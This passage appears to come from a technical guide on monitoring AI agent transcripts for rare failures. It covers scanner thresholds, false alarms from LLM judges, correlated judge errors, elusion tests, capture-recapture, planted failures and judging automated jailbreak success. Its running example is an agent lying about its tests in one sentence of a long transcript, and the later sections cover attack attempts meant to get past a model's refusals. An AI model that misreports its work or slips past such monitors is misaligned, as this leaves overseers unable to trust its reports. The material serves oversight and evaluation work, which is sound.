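A developer with a fixed number of review hours can set the final threshold by how many transcripts reviewers have time to read. If reviewers have 50 hours, they can read 300 transcripts. The judge scores all 10,089 transcripts that the scanner flagged, and the reviewers read the 300 with the highest scores. The developer then doesn't have to estimate a very low flag rate from a sample. Only about 3 transcripts in a random sample of 10,000 would reach the final queue, which is too few to set a threshold.

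Without a fixed budget, the developer can weigh the cost of a miss against the cost of a false alarm. The cost of a false alarm is mainly the time it takes to read one transcript. If missing a failure is as bad as wasting 1,000 readings, a transcript is worth reading when its chance of being a failure is above 1 in 1,000. This rule only works directly if the scanner's scores are accurate probabilities. Otherwise, the developer can compare the totals at several thresholds. Here are three for the first scanner used alone, with the cost measured in readings:

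| Threshold | Flags | Failures caught | Total cost if a miss costs 100 readings | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,000 | 70 | 5,000 | 32,000 | 302,000 |
| Medium | 10,089 | 90 | 11,089 | 20,089 | 110,089 |
| Loose | 50,000 | 97 | 50,300 | 53,000 | 80,000 |

Each total is the number of flags plus the harm from missed failures, measured in readings. Going from the strict threshold to the medium one requires about 400 extra readings for each extra failure caught, and going from medium to loose requires about 5,700. The medium threshold is therefore best if catching a failure is worth more than 400 readings but less than 5,700.

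The weakness of this method is that the developer must know the recall at every threshold. With 12 known failures, the difference between 90% and 97% recall is less than one failure, so the developer can't measure it. In practice, developers often choose the threshold based on their budget.

The thresholds for the two stages interact. A looser first threshold gives the judge more to read and may send more transcripts to people. *CascadeFilter* (2026) sets both thresholds together by searching a grid of pairs for the one with the lowest total cost that still reaches a target accuracy. The developer can calculate the costs without labels but needs labels to measure accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare, so the developer would have to set a target for recall instead, and measuring recall again depends on the known failures.

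### Cutting false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of reducing false alarms in a working system. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to check samples of the tools' output for problems. Each judge, called an evaluator, looks for one kind of failure, such as false facts, excessive praise or text that breaks off in the middle. The evaluators send cases to analysts without blocking anything, and the analysts decide whether the product needs to change.

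False alarms had overwhelmed the analysts. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, even though the product had not gotten worse. The team had a second LLM judge re-examine 140,000 failures reported over six months, and it did not confirm 94% of them.

The team made three changes across 21 evaluators:

- **Repeated runs.** Many evaluators now judge each case up to three, four or five times with the same model and rubric, and report a failure only if every run does. The process stops at the first passing verdict, so most cases need only about one run. Cases with mixed verdicts go into a separate record.
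- **Choice of model.** The team chose the judge model for each evaluator separately, together with the number of runs.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the evaluator, a failure now has to be unambiguous, has to dominate the response, or has to show in the response as a whole, not just match one item on a checklist.

Under the old rubric for excessive praise, three phrases of praise close together were enough for a failure, so the evaluator flagged warm but useful feedback. The new rubric requires at least five, and the praise must visibly displace the educational content.

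The team used two sets of synthetic cases to choose the evaluators' settings. The first was a benchmark of 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases, which showed how often each evaluator raised a flag. The second was a pool of 570 egregious failures, between 12 and 79 per evaluator, which showed whether each evaluator still flagged severe cases. Evaluators for critical problems such as student safety had to catch every case in their part of the pool. Among the settings that passed these checks, the team preferred the one with the fewest benchmark flags, then the cheapest. The pool ruled out some settings, including a revised rubric that passed a response ignoring a student's distress.

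| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Share of the benchmark flagged by the median evaluator | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Share of severe cases caught, by evaluator | 73.3% to 100% | 100% for all 21 |

False alarms fell by 99%, and the evaluators also found more real failures, partly because the team tightened some rubrics while softening others. For example, the evaluator for mathematical errors went from catching 73.3% of its severe cases to all of them.

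Judging from Rohlfs and colleagues' records, rubric changes seem to have mattered most, though they didn't test the three changes separately. The evaluator for reading level went from flagging 11.28% of the benchmark to none with a single run. In an early trial on three critical evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40% on average. If the runs had made their errors independently, nearly all the false alarms would have disappeared.

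The headline precision is probably too high, because the team chose the settings on the same benchmark that produced the results. People checked all 88 later flags by hand but relied partly on fixed rules for the 4,002 earlier ones. The paper also lists 20 flags for incomplete answers as false alarms in the main text but as real failures in a table note. Only the main text fits the total of 43 confirmed failures, because the evaluators for malformed and truncated text already account for 30 of them. Without those two evaluators, 13 of the remaining 58 flags were real, a precision of 22%.

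The benchmark also consists of cases designed to be difficult, so failures should be rarer in ordinary traffic. If they were a tenth as common and the false positive rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 49% to about 9%.

### What a pool of severe cases leaves untested

A pool of severe cases helps prevent making a scanner so lenient that it passes obvious failures, but it can't show how many less obvious failures the scanner now passes. At MagicSchool, people dropped borderline cases from the pool, along with cases on which the human reviewers and LLM judges disagreed. This removed many of the failures that judges tend to miss, so a high score was likely from the start. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that the approach is somewhat circular and don't present the 100% as an estimate of general recall. Even for severe cases, the smallest group had only 12, which gives a lower confidence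 limit on recall of 73.5% by the two-sided exact method.

The changes that removed false alarms are also the most likely to hide subtle failures. Requiring the failure to dominate the response makes sense when screening for excessive praise, but it would be a serious mistake in the running example, because an agent can lie about its tests in one sentence of a very long transcript. Even if a pool of transcripts were full of such lies, the scan results would not show that the screen had missed them.

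Requiring repeated runs to agree also misses real failures. If each run independently catches a borderline failure 90% of the time, three runs all catch it only 73% of the time, and five runs 59%. Every run catches an unmistakable failure, so the loss can't be measured on a pool of unmistakable failures. The team judged the loss acceptable for an analysts' queue but not for frontline moderation.

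A developer could keep a second pool of subtle failures and report recall on it separately, without requiring 100%. Reviewers could also read some of the cases with mixed verdicts, where borderline failures are likely to end up.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges can remove false alarms only if the judges make different mistakes. A team can ask a sceptical second judge to argue against each flag, as in the search of 8,600 coding sessions, or have a panel of judges vote.

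Suppose two judges each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the developer flags a transcript only if both judges do. The result depends heavily on the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation between errors | Failures flagged by both | False alarms from both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.56 | 86 | 5,643 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The middle figure was measured in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses on 400 pairs from a standard test set. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation may differ for rare failures, but the table shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

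The formula for the effective number of cases, used earlier for failures from the same incident, also applies to judges. The three models counted as about 1.4 independent judges, and ten judges based on five smaller open models counted as about 3.5. Adding the five open models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different errors. However, a panel with more independent judges is not necessarily more accurate. On those 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

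Other studies find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. People often disagree on these questions too, so some apparent errors may be matters of interpretation.

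Shared errors also limit screening in stages. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two cheap classifier-like models as a first stage before LLM judges, using human ratings of essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. On the cheap models' most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time. Staging saved money but never beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points.

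In the running example, suppose the judge repeated the scanner's mistake on just 10% of the false alarms and kept its 2% error rate on the rest. About 1,180 false alarms would remain instead of 200, and precision would fall from 30% to 7%.

The effect of shared errors depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. If every judge must flag a transcript, shared false alarms remain, but shared misses do less harm than separate ones, as the table shows. If a single flag is enough, shared misses are the problem, because the extra judges add false alarms without finding the failures that the first one missed. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines such misses in panels that check factual claims without access to a source. Since the judges may all overlook the same false claim, it treats a unanimous pass as weak evidence in high-risk cases and has those cases checked against sources.

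A sceptical judge also needs testing on known failures, because a model told to find reasons for doubt can reject a correct verdict. Some of the 94% of flagged failures that MagicSchool's second judge did not corroborate may have been real.

Giving the second judge different evidence may help more than giving it a different name or prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, which uses the model's activations, agreed less with a text classifier on how to rank exchanges than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. In the running example, the first scanner could read the agent's messages, and the judge could compare them with a separate log of the commands that actually ran.

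The developer can measure shared false alarms directly by labelling a sample of the scanner's flags and counting how many harmless ones the judge also flags. Shared misses are much harder to measure. Two judges with 90% recall would each miss only about one of the 12 known failures, which is too few to show whether they tend to miss the same ones.

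## Estimating missed failures and the true base rate

In the running example, reviewers read every flagged transcript and confirmed 90 failures. The other 10 are among the 989,911 unflagged transcripts, and the most direct way to learn about them is to read a random sample of those transcripts.

Reading flagged transcripts can't replace this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove it by comparing two cases with identical flagged items. The unflagged items are all harmless in the first case and all failures in the second. Someone who has read only the flagged items has the same evidence in both cases, so they can't rule out the second without a further assumption. Extrapolating from the 12 known failures relies on one such assumption, that the scanner catches hidden failures about as often as known ones.

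### The elusion test

Lawyers face the same problem when they have to hand over all the relevant documents in a large collection of emails and files. Software chooses which documents people read, and nobody reads the rest, which is called the null set. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the proportion of the null set that is relevant. An elusion test estimates this proportion from a random sample of the null set.

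Elusion is different from the miss rate. In the running example, the scanner misses 10 of 100 failures, so its miss rate is 10%. But those 10 are the only failures among 989,911 unflagged transcripts, so elusion is 0.001%.

In e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), the search scientist Herbert Roitblat describes a pass-or-fail version. The lawyers decide the highest elusion they would accept, calculate the sample size, and pass the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. For 95% confidence, the sample size is

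n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − highest acceptable elusion)

The calculation is the same as for the exact limit on recall. Ruling out elusion above 1% takes 299 documents, and ruling out elusion above 0.5% takes 598.

The elusion test became popular partly because it requires less reading than the alternatives. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* points out that measuring recall on a random sample of the whole collection takes a great deal of work when relevant documents are rare. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which a court found an elusion test a reasonable and proportional check on an agreed keyword search.

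### Objections from legal practice

Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, object that low elusion may mean only that relevant documents are rare. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion of just 1%. The problem is worse in the running example, where a scanner that flagged nothing would have an elusion of 0.01%, and a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would still contain no failures 74% of the time.

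*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) also criticises the habit of reading a random sample of about 2,400 documents whatever the collection. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, but those are percentages of the whole collection, not of the relevant documents. In the running example, 2 points would be 20,000 transcripts, or 200 times the number of failures. The paper recommends describing such a sample simply as a random sample of 2,400.

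An elusion test also misses some human errors, because it only covers documents that nobody has read and so can't find relevant ones that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample contained no relevant documents, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the process had classified each document, and recall came out at 64%. Courts in two large US cases have refused to accept an elusion sample alone. The article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, but the objection is still sound.

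Grossman and Cormack's remedy is to mix three random samples and give them to a reviewer who doesn't know which sample each document came from. They suggest 400 documents that the reviewers accepted, 400 that the reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. The developer in the example could likewise mix some rejected flags into the sample of unflagged transcripts. If the reviewers had wrongly rejected 10 of the 90 failures that the scanner flagged, only the rejected flags could reveal those mistakes.

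A random sample can also find much less than a targeted search. In a lawsuit between Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706, according to the decision on FindLaw. It found two relevant ones, which suggests about 490 in the whole set, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,800. A further search of the null set, requested by O2COOL, returned 28 documents, all relevant, and a second search returned 18 more, according to the law firm Sidley. Targeted searches don't show how many relevant documents remain, but Grossman and Cormack recommend them when relevant documents are rare and people can guess what the missing ones look like. In the running example, the developer could search the unflagged transcripts for runs in which the agent changed the code after its last test.

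### An elusion test in the running example

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of the 989,911 unflagged transcripts and find no failures. The number of missed failures that remains plausible depends on the size of the sample:

| Transcripts read | Reading time for one person | Missed failures still possible at 95% confidence | Lower limit on recall | Chance of a clean sample if 10 failures are there |
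|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 months | about 990 | 8% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 2.5 years | 97 | 48% | 74% |
| 256,000 | 21 years | 9 | 91% | 5% |

The lower limit on recall is the 90 failures found, divided by those 90 plus the highest plausible number missed. After three months of reading, the developer would know only that the scanner had caught at least 8% of the failures. To rule out ten or more misses, the developer would have to read about 256,000 outputs without finding a missed failure. This would probably not work, because a sample that large would usually include some of the 10 failures the scanner missed.

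The sample size comes from a formula that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for ruling out m or more misses among N unflagged items:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

They also prove that a method can't improve on this by much if it makes no assumption about where the failures are, even if it chooses each transcript based on the previous ones. To rule out ten or more misses with 95% confidence, and to do so at least 95% of the time when there are none, such a method must read at least 89,000 unflagged transcripts on average.

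At a very low base rate, a few known failures are therefore more useful than months of random reading, provided they resemble the hidden ones. If the scanner caught all 12 in a fair test, the exact lower limit on its recall is 78%. Having found 90 failures, the developer can estimate that the corpus contains at most about 115, of which the scanner missed at most about 25. The upper limit on missed failures from the clean sample of 3,000 is 40 times as high.

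However, the developer can't practically check whether the known failures are representative. If the scanner had caught only half of the failures, it would have missed another 90, and reviewers would need to read about 32,000 unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. The check is much easier when failures are common. If the scanner had found 9,000 failures instead of 90, a sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts with no failures would be enough on its own to show that recall was at least 90%.

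### Sampling by scanner score

Reviewers can find more missed failures by reading more of the transcripts that the scanner nearly flagged. The procedure has six steps:

1. Sort the unflagged transcripts by score and divide them into bands.
2. Choose how many to read from each band, with the largest share from the band just below the threshold.
3. Draw that number at random within each band.
4. Have people read the transcripts without seeing the scores.
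5. Count each failure they find as the size of its band divided by the number read from that band.
6. Add up the results to estimate the total number missed.

Suppose six of the 10 missed failures scored just below the threshold, three scored in the middle, and one scored very low. The developer divides 3,000 readings like this:

| Band | Transcripts | Missed failures | Transcripts read | Each failure found counts as | Failures found on average |
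|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 3 | 500 | 180 | 0.02 |
| Lowest | 889,911 | 1 | 500 | 1,780 | 0.0006 |

Reviewers would find 1.2 failures on average, about 40 times as many as in a simple random sample of the same size. Each would show what the scanner misses and whether the threshold is too strict.

The estimate is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off. If the sample had included the failure in the lowest band, the estimated total would have risen by 1,780. The design is also worse at ruling out failures that the scanner doesn't recognise at all. Finding no failures in a sample of 500 from the lowest band is compatible with up to about 5,300 failures there, whereas the simple random sample of 3,000 put an upper limit of about 990 on failures in the whole unflagged set. A developer who mainly worries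 about subtle failures should therefore read more from the lowest band, even though reviewers will rarely find anything there.

An LLM could label the sample instead of people, as in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). The paper warns that the LLM may make more mistakes on content with high risk scores. If so, error rates measured on a more convenient set would be wrong for the sample, and so would any correction based on them.

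### Comparing two scanners

Another way to estimate the total is capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. *Context Engineering* (2026) notes that software engineers have applied the idea to code inspections by two reviewers.

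For failures, two scanners take the place of the two catches. The usual formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

total failures = failures found by A × failures found by B / failures found by both

Suppose scanner A finds 90 confirmed failures, scanner B finds 80, and 72 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. Together the scanners have found 98, so about two remain undetected. This method requires reading the second scanner's extra flags but, unlike the elusion test, no unflagged transcripts.

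*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula. For transcripts, these mean that the corpus doesn't change between scans, every failure is equally likely to be caught, the scanners catch failures independently, and nobody misidentifies a case. To meet the last assumption, reviewers must confirm the flags before anyone counts them.

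The second and third assumptions usually don't hold, because some failures are easier for every scanner to catch. In the earlier example with 50 blatant and 50 subtle failures, suppose each of two scanners independently catches 95% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 62.5 failures, and they have 49.6 in common. The estimated total is 62.5 × 62.5 / 49.6, or about 79. The scanners have found about 75 different failures, so the developer would think about 3 remained when about 25 did.

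*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) makes such an estimate for a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets, a search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 appeared in both. A variant of the formula for small counts gave an estimated total of about 91, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. The paper treats this total as a diagnostic rather than a count of the population, because searches that tend to find the same cases make the estimate too low.

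The developer can test whether A and B are independent by checking whether B catches the failures that A misses as often as those that A catches. The 12 known failures are too few for this. A few hundred planted failures would include enough that A misses to reveal a large difference, but only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

If the developer can sort the confirmed failures by kind, applying the formula to each kind separately reduces the bias. In the example, this gives the correct totals of 50 blatant failures and 50 subtle ones. But no formula can estimate how many failures there are of a kind that neither scanner ever catches. This is another reason to give the two scanners different evidence.

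### Planting failures in the corpus

Planted failures can also test the entire search if the developer hides them in the corpus before the scan. They then pass through every stage where a real failure could be lost: the export from the servers, the scanner, any second judge and the human reviewers. Losses compound across stages, and Grossman and Cormack calculate that three stages with 70% recall each let only 34% of relevant documents through.

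In the running example, the developer could create 200 failures and insert them into the stored logs at the source, with ordinary names and dates. One person keeps the list of planted transcripts, and the reviewers don't know which ones are on it. Suppose the reviewers confirm 162 of the planted failures and 81 real ones. The whole search then has 81% recall on planted failures. If its recall on real failures is the same, the corpus contains about 81 / 0.81 = 100 of them.

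If the scanner alone caught 180 of the planted failures, the other 18 losses must have come from the reviewers. If every planted failure from one server went missing, the scan probably skipped that server. These checks are useful even when the planted failures are too obvious to measure recall fairly, because losing an obvious failure points to a fault in the process. The developer must remove the planted failures afterwards so that nobody counts them as real.

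### Correcting the flag rate

Sometimes nobody reads the flags, and the developer wants to estimate the base rate from the flag rate alone. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for this in 1978, for medical and similar tests. It rearranges the equation that connects the flag rate to recall and the false positive rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows for LLM judges:

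base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, so the numerator is the flag rate minus the false positive rate. In the running example, that is 1.0089% − 1%, or 0.0089%. Dividing by 0.89 gives the correct base rate of 0.01%.

The correction is nearly useless here, however, because it depends on a tiny difference between two almost equal numbers. With the flag rate at 1.0089% and recall at 90%, a small error in the false positive rate changes the answer completely:

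| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0.98% | 325 |
| 0.99% | 212 |
| 1.00% | 100 |
| 1.01% | −12 |

Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million labelled harmless transcripts, nearly four times the whole corpus. An error in recall affects the estimate far less. Assuming a recall of 70% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 100 to 129.

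*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* also concludes that, in content moderation, false positives cause most of the error in an uncorrected estimate when violations are rare. In the example, missed failures lower the scanner's flag rate by 10% of the base rate, and false alarms raise it by 100 times the base rate.

The correction can also fail because the judge is poor. The denominator is Youden's J, and Fiedler warns that when J is close to zero, the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing. But even a good J, such as the example scanner's 0.89, isn't enough when failures are rare.

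*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 87.1% of the similar ones and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, to avoid negative results. For a failure as rare as 1 in 10,000, such a rule would give an estimate of zero about half the time. The 3.2% is also uncertain because it comes from only 3 errors in 94 pairs. The true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to 9%.

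Low recall can make the flagged rate much lower than the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had found. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the corrected rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. The paper presents this as a rough illustration because it measured recall on kinds of defect, not on single turns of conversation. On one set, the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate.

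Lee and colleagues propose using early results to choose how many good and bad cases to label, so that the interval is as narrow as possible. If failures are very rare and the goal is only to estimate the base rate, nearly all the labels should go to harmless transcripts, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. To measure recall, the developer needs to label mostly failures instead.

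In the running example, reviewers have read every flag, so the developer knows that 90 are real and doesn't need to estimate the false positive rate. Dividing 90 by the recall gives the total number of failures, and the remaining uncertainty is mainly about recall. If reading every flag takes too long, reading a random sample of them still gives a far better estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

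### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on a large collection with human labels on a small random sample. The human labels give an unbiased estimate, and the judge's verdicts make it more precise. Fiedler gives the formula for PPI++, a refined version of the method:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the collection − judge's rate in the sample)

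If the judge flags a smaller share of the sample than of the collection, the sample probably contains unusually few failures, so the formula raises the human estimate. The weight λ determines the size of the increase and is larger when the judge's verdicts agree more closely with the human ones. The method doesn't require separate figures for the judge's recall and false positive rate.

When failures are common, this can save a lot of reading. Suppose 20% of transcripts are failures, and the scanner has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, as before. Using its verdicts with the best λ reduces the variance of the estimate by 83%, as much as labelling nearly six times as many transcripts would.

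At the example's base rate of 0.01%, the same scanner reduces the variance by only 0.8%, so reading 3,000 transcripts with its help would be about as informative as reading 3,024 without it. Nearly all its flags are false alarms, which makes the number of flags in a sample almost useless for estimating the number of failures. Fixing λ at 1 would make the estimate much less accurate. If the scanner flagged 25 of the 3,000 transcripts instead of the expected 30, and none of the 3,000 was a failure, the formula would estimate about 1,760 failures in the corpus.

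*Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents prediction-powered inference as a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. The test uses a normal approximation, which works for large samples with a reasonable number of failures. A random sample from the example's corpus will probably contain no failures, which would make the approximation unreliable. For rare failures, the exact limits from an elusion test are safer, though wide.

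### What a scan that finds nothing shows

Suppose the scanner flags 10,000 transcripts in a new corpus of a million, and reviewers confirm no failures among them. As before, a scanner that catches each failure independently with probability r misses all n of them with probability (1 − r)^n. The developer can exclude any n for which this is below 5%:

| Recall | Number of failures that the empty scan excludes |
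|---|---|
| 78% | 2 or more |
| 61% | 4 or more |
| 47% | 5 or more |
| 22% | about 12 or more |
| 5% | 59 or more |

The first four values are the exact lower limits for a scanner that catches every known failure in tests on 12, 6, 4 and 2 independent cases. Because each limit could be wrong 5% of the time, the combined statement holds with at least 90% confidence.

This result is much stronger than an elusion test could give, but it only applies to failures like the known ones. If the scanner can't detect some kind of failure, r is zero for that kind, and the scan gives no upper bound on how many there are. Failures from one incident also tend to be missed together, so the numbers in the table are better understood as counts of incidents than of transcripts.

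If the scanner flags nothing, the developer should first suspect a fault. A scanner that usually flags 1% of harmless transcripts should flag about 10,000 in a million. If it flags none, the software may have failed to read the files, or a new version of the judge model may be giving lower scores. Adding a few known failures to the set would show whether the scan was working.

A careful report of an empty scan might state that the scan covered all 1,000,000 transcripts in an independent record of the runs, and that reviewers read all 10,000 flags and confirmed no failures. It would add that the scanner caught all 12 known failures, which came from six incidents and were not used to design it. If hidden failures are as easy to catch as those, the corpus is unlikely to contain failures from four or more separate incidents. The report would also say that a random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts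 contained no failures, and that without any assumption about what failures look like, up to about 990 could remain among the unflagged transcripts.

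## Screening the outputs of red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail, for example by asking for dangerous instructions in ways meant to get past its refusals. A program can make thousands of such attempts, and the model refuses or gives a useless answer to most of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes one method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Automated red-teaming therefore needs a scanner to find the few attempts that made the model fail.

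*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) lists keyword rules, LLM judges and human reviewers as ways to score red-teaming attempts. Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scorer counts as successes.

### Choosing a judge from a few confirmed successes

Suppose a team has made 10,000 automated attempts and has 12 confirmed successes from earlier manual testing. It can choose a judge as the developer in the running example did, by comparing candidates at the same flag rate. Each attack method counts as one incident, so the team should hold out all the successes from some methods for the final test.

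The team also has to define a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. In one of their tests, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two automated evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers the researchers reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

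In their own labels, Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successes even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. If a team used the same definition and its 12 known successes all involved weapons, it couldn't use them to test how well a judge applies the rule for fake news.

### How judge errors change the success rate

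Suppose 50 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 45 of the successes and wrongly flags 199 of the 9,950 failed attempts. The team then reports 244 successes, a rate of 2.44% when the true rate is 0.5%, and only 45 of the 244 (18%) are real.

The judge's errors also distort comparisons between models. If a second model had 100 real successes, twice as many as the first, the same judge would report 288, only 18% more than it reported for the first. The judge may also make more errors on one model's style of answer. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the failed attempts on another model with 50 real successes, it would report about 344, making that model look 41% more vulnerable than the first even though the two were equally vulnerable.

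A judge's total can be right by accident. With a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, the judge would flag 30 real successes and 20 failed attempts, which add up to the correct total of 50. The team therefore has to compare individual verdicts with human labels, as well as the overall rates.

### Judges compared with human labels

Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on 1,040 responses to one kind of attack. One of the researchers labelled the same responses by hand and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. The published counts for four of the evaluators give these results:

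| Evaluator | Successes caught, out of 48 | Failed attempts wrongly flagged, out of 992 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule for refusals | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

Of the four, OpenAI Moderation reported the rate closest to the human figure, but it missed 35 of the 48 successes. GPT-4o, given a yes-or-no prompt that stated the criteria for harm, agreed with the human labels more than any other evaluator did.

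The measured success rate also depends on the threshold. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, the same as the human rate, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The published agreement score implies that about a third of the successes at the lower threshold were responses the researcher had not counted as successes.

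The choice of evaluator also changed which model looked safer. According to the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of attempts against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama-3's refusals of requests about bombs and other weapons. One person labeled the outputs and could not check every factual claim, so another annotator might have arrived at somewhat different rates.

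*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a larger reversal. An attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

A good validation score doesn't rule out such problems. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 outputs. All five errors were harmless outputs that it counted as successful attacks. The published agreement scores imply that about half of the outputs were harmless, so it wrongly flagged about one harmless output in ten. At that rate, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms on the 10,000 attempts in the example. The real number would probably be lower, because many failed attempts are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

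### Searches that collect the judge's mistakes

A scanner can't change the transcripts in stored logs, but a red-teaming program often uses the judge's scores to decide which outputs to keep or what to try next. The program keeps high-scoring outputs even when the judge has misread them, so the judge's accuracy on the first known cases overstates its accuracy on the final outputs. Similarly, when a developer tests many scanners and picks the best scorer, its test score overstates its accuracy.

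Suppose the program makes 100 attempts at each request and keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge has a false positive rate of 2% and makes its errors independently, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

The program would report success on about 87 of 100 requests even if the model had never misbehaved. With 10 attempts per request, it would report about 18.

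The problem also grows when a program builds on its earlier finds. In the example, suppose the program writes 10 variations of each of the 244 flagged attempts, half of the variations on real successes also succeed, and half of the variations on false alarms mislead the judge in the same way. The judge's false positive rate would then rise from 2% in the first round to about 46% on the new attempts. Testing the judge on known cases from the first round would not reveal this increase.

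*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 6,642 human labels on outputs from five attack methods and four models. One judge, StrongREJECT, first screened all the outputs, and people then labeled only those it flagged. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.

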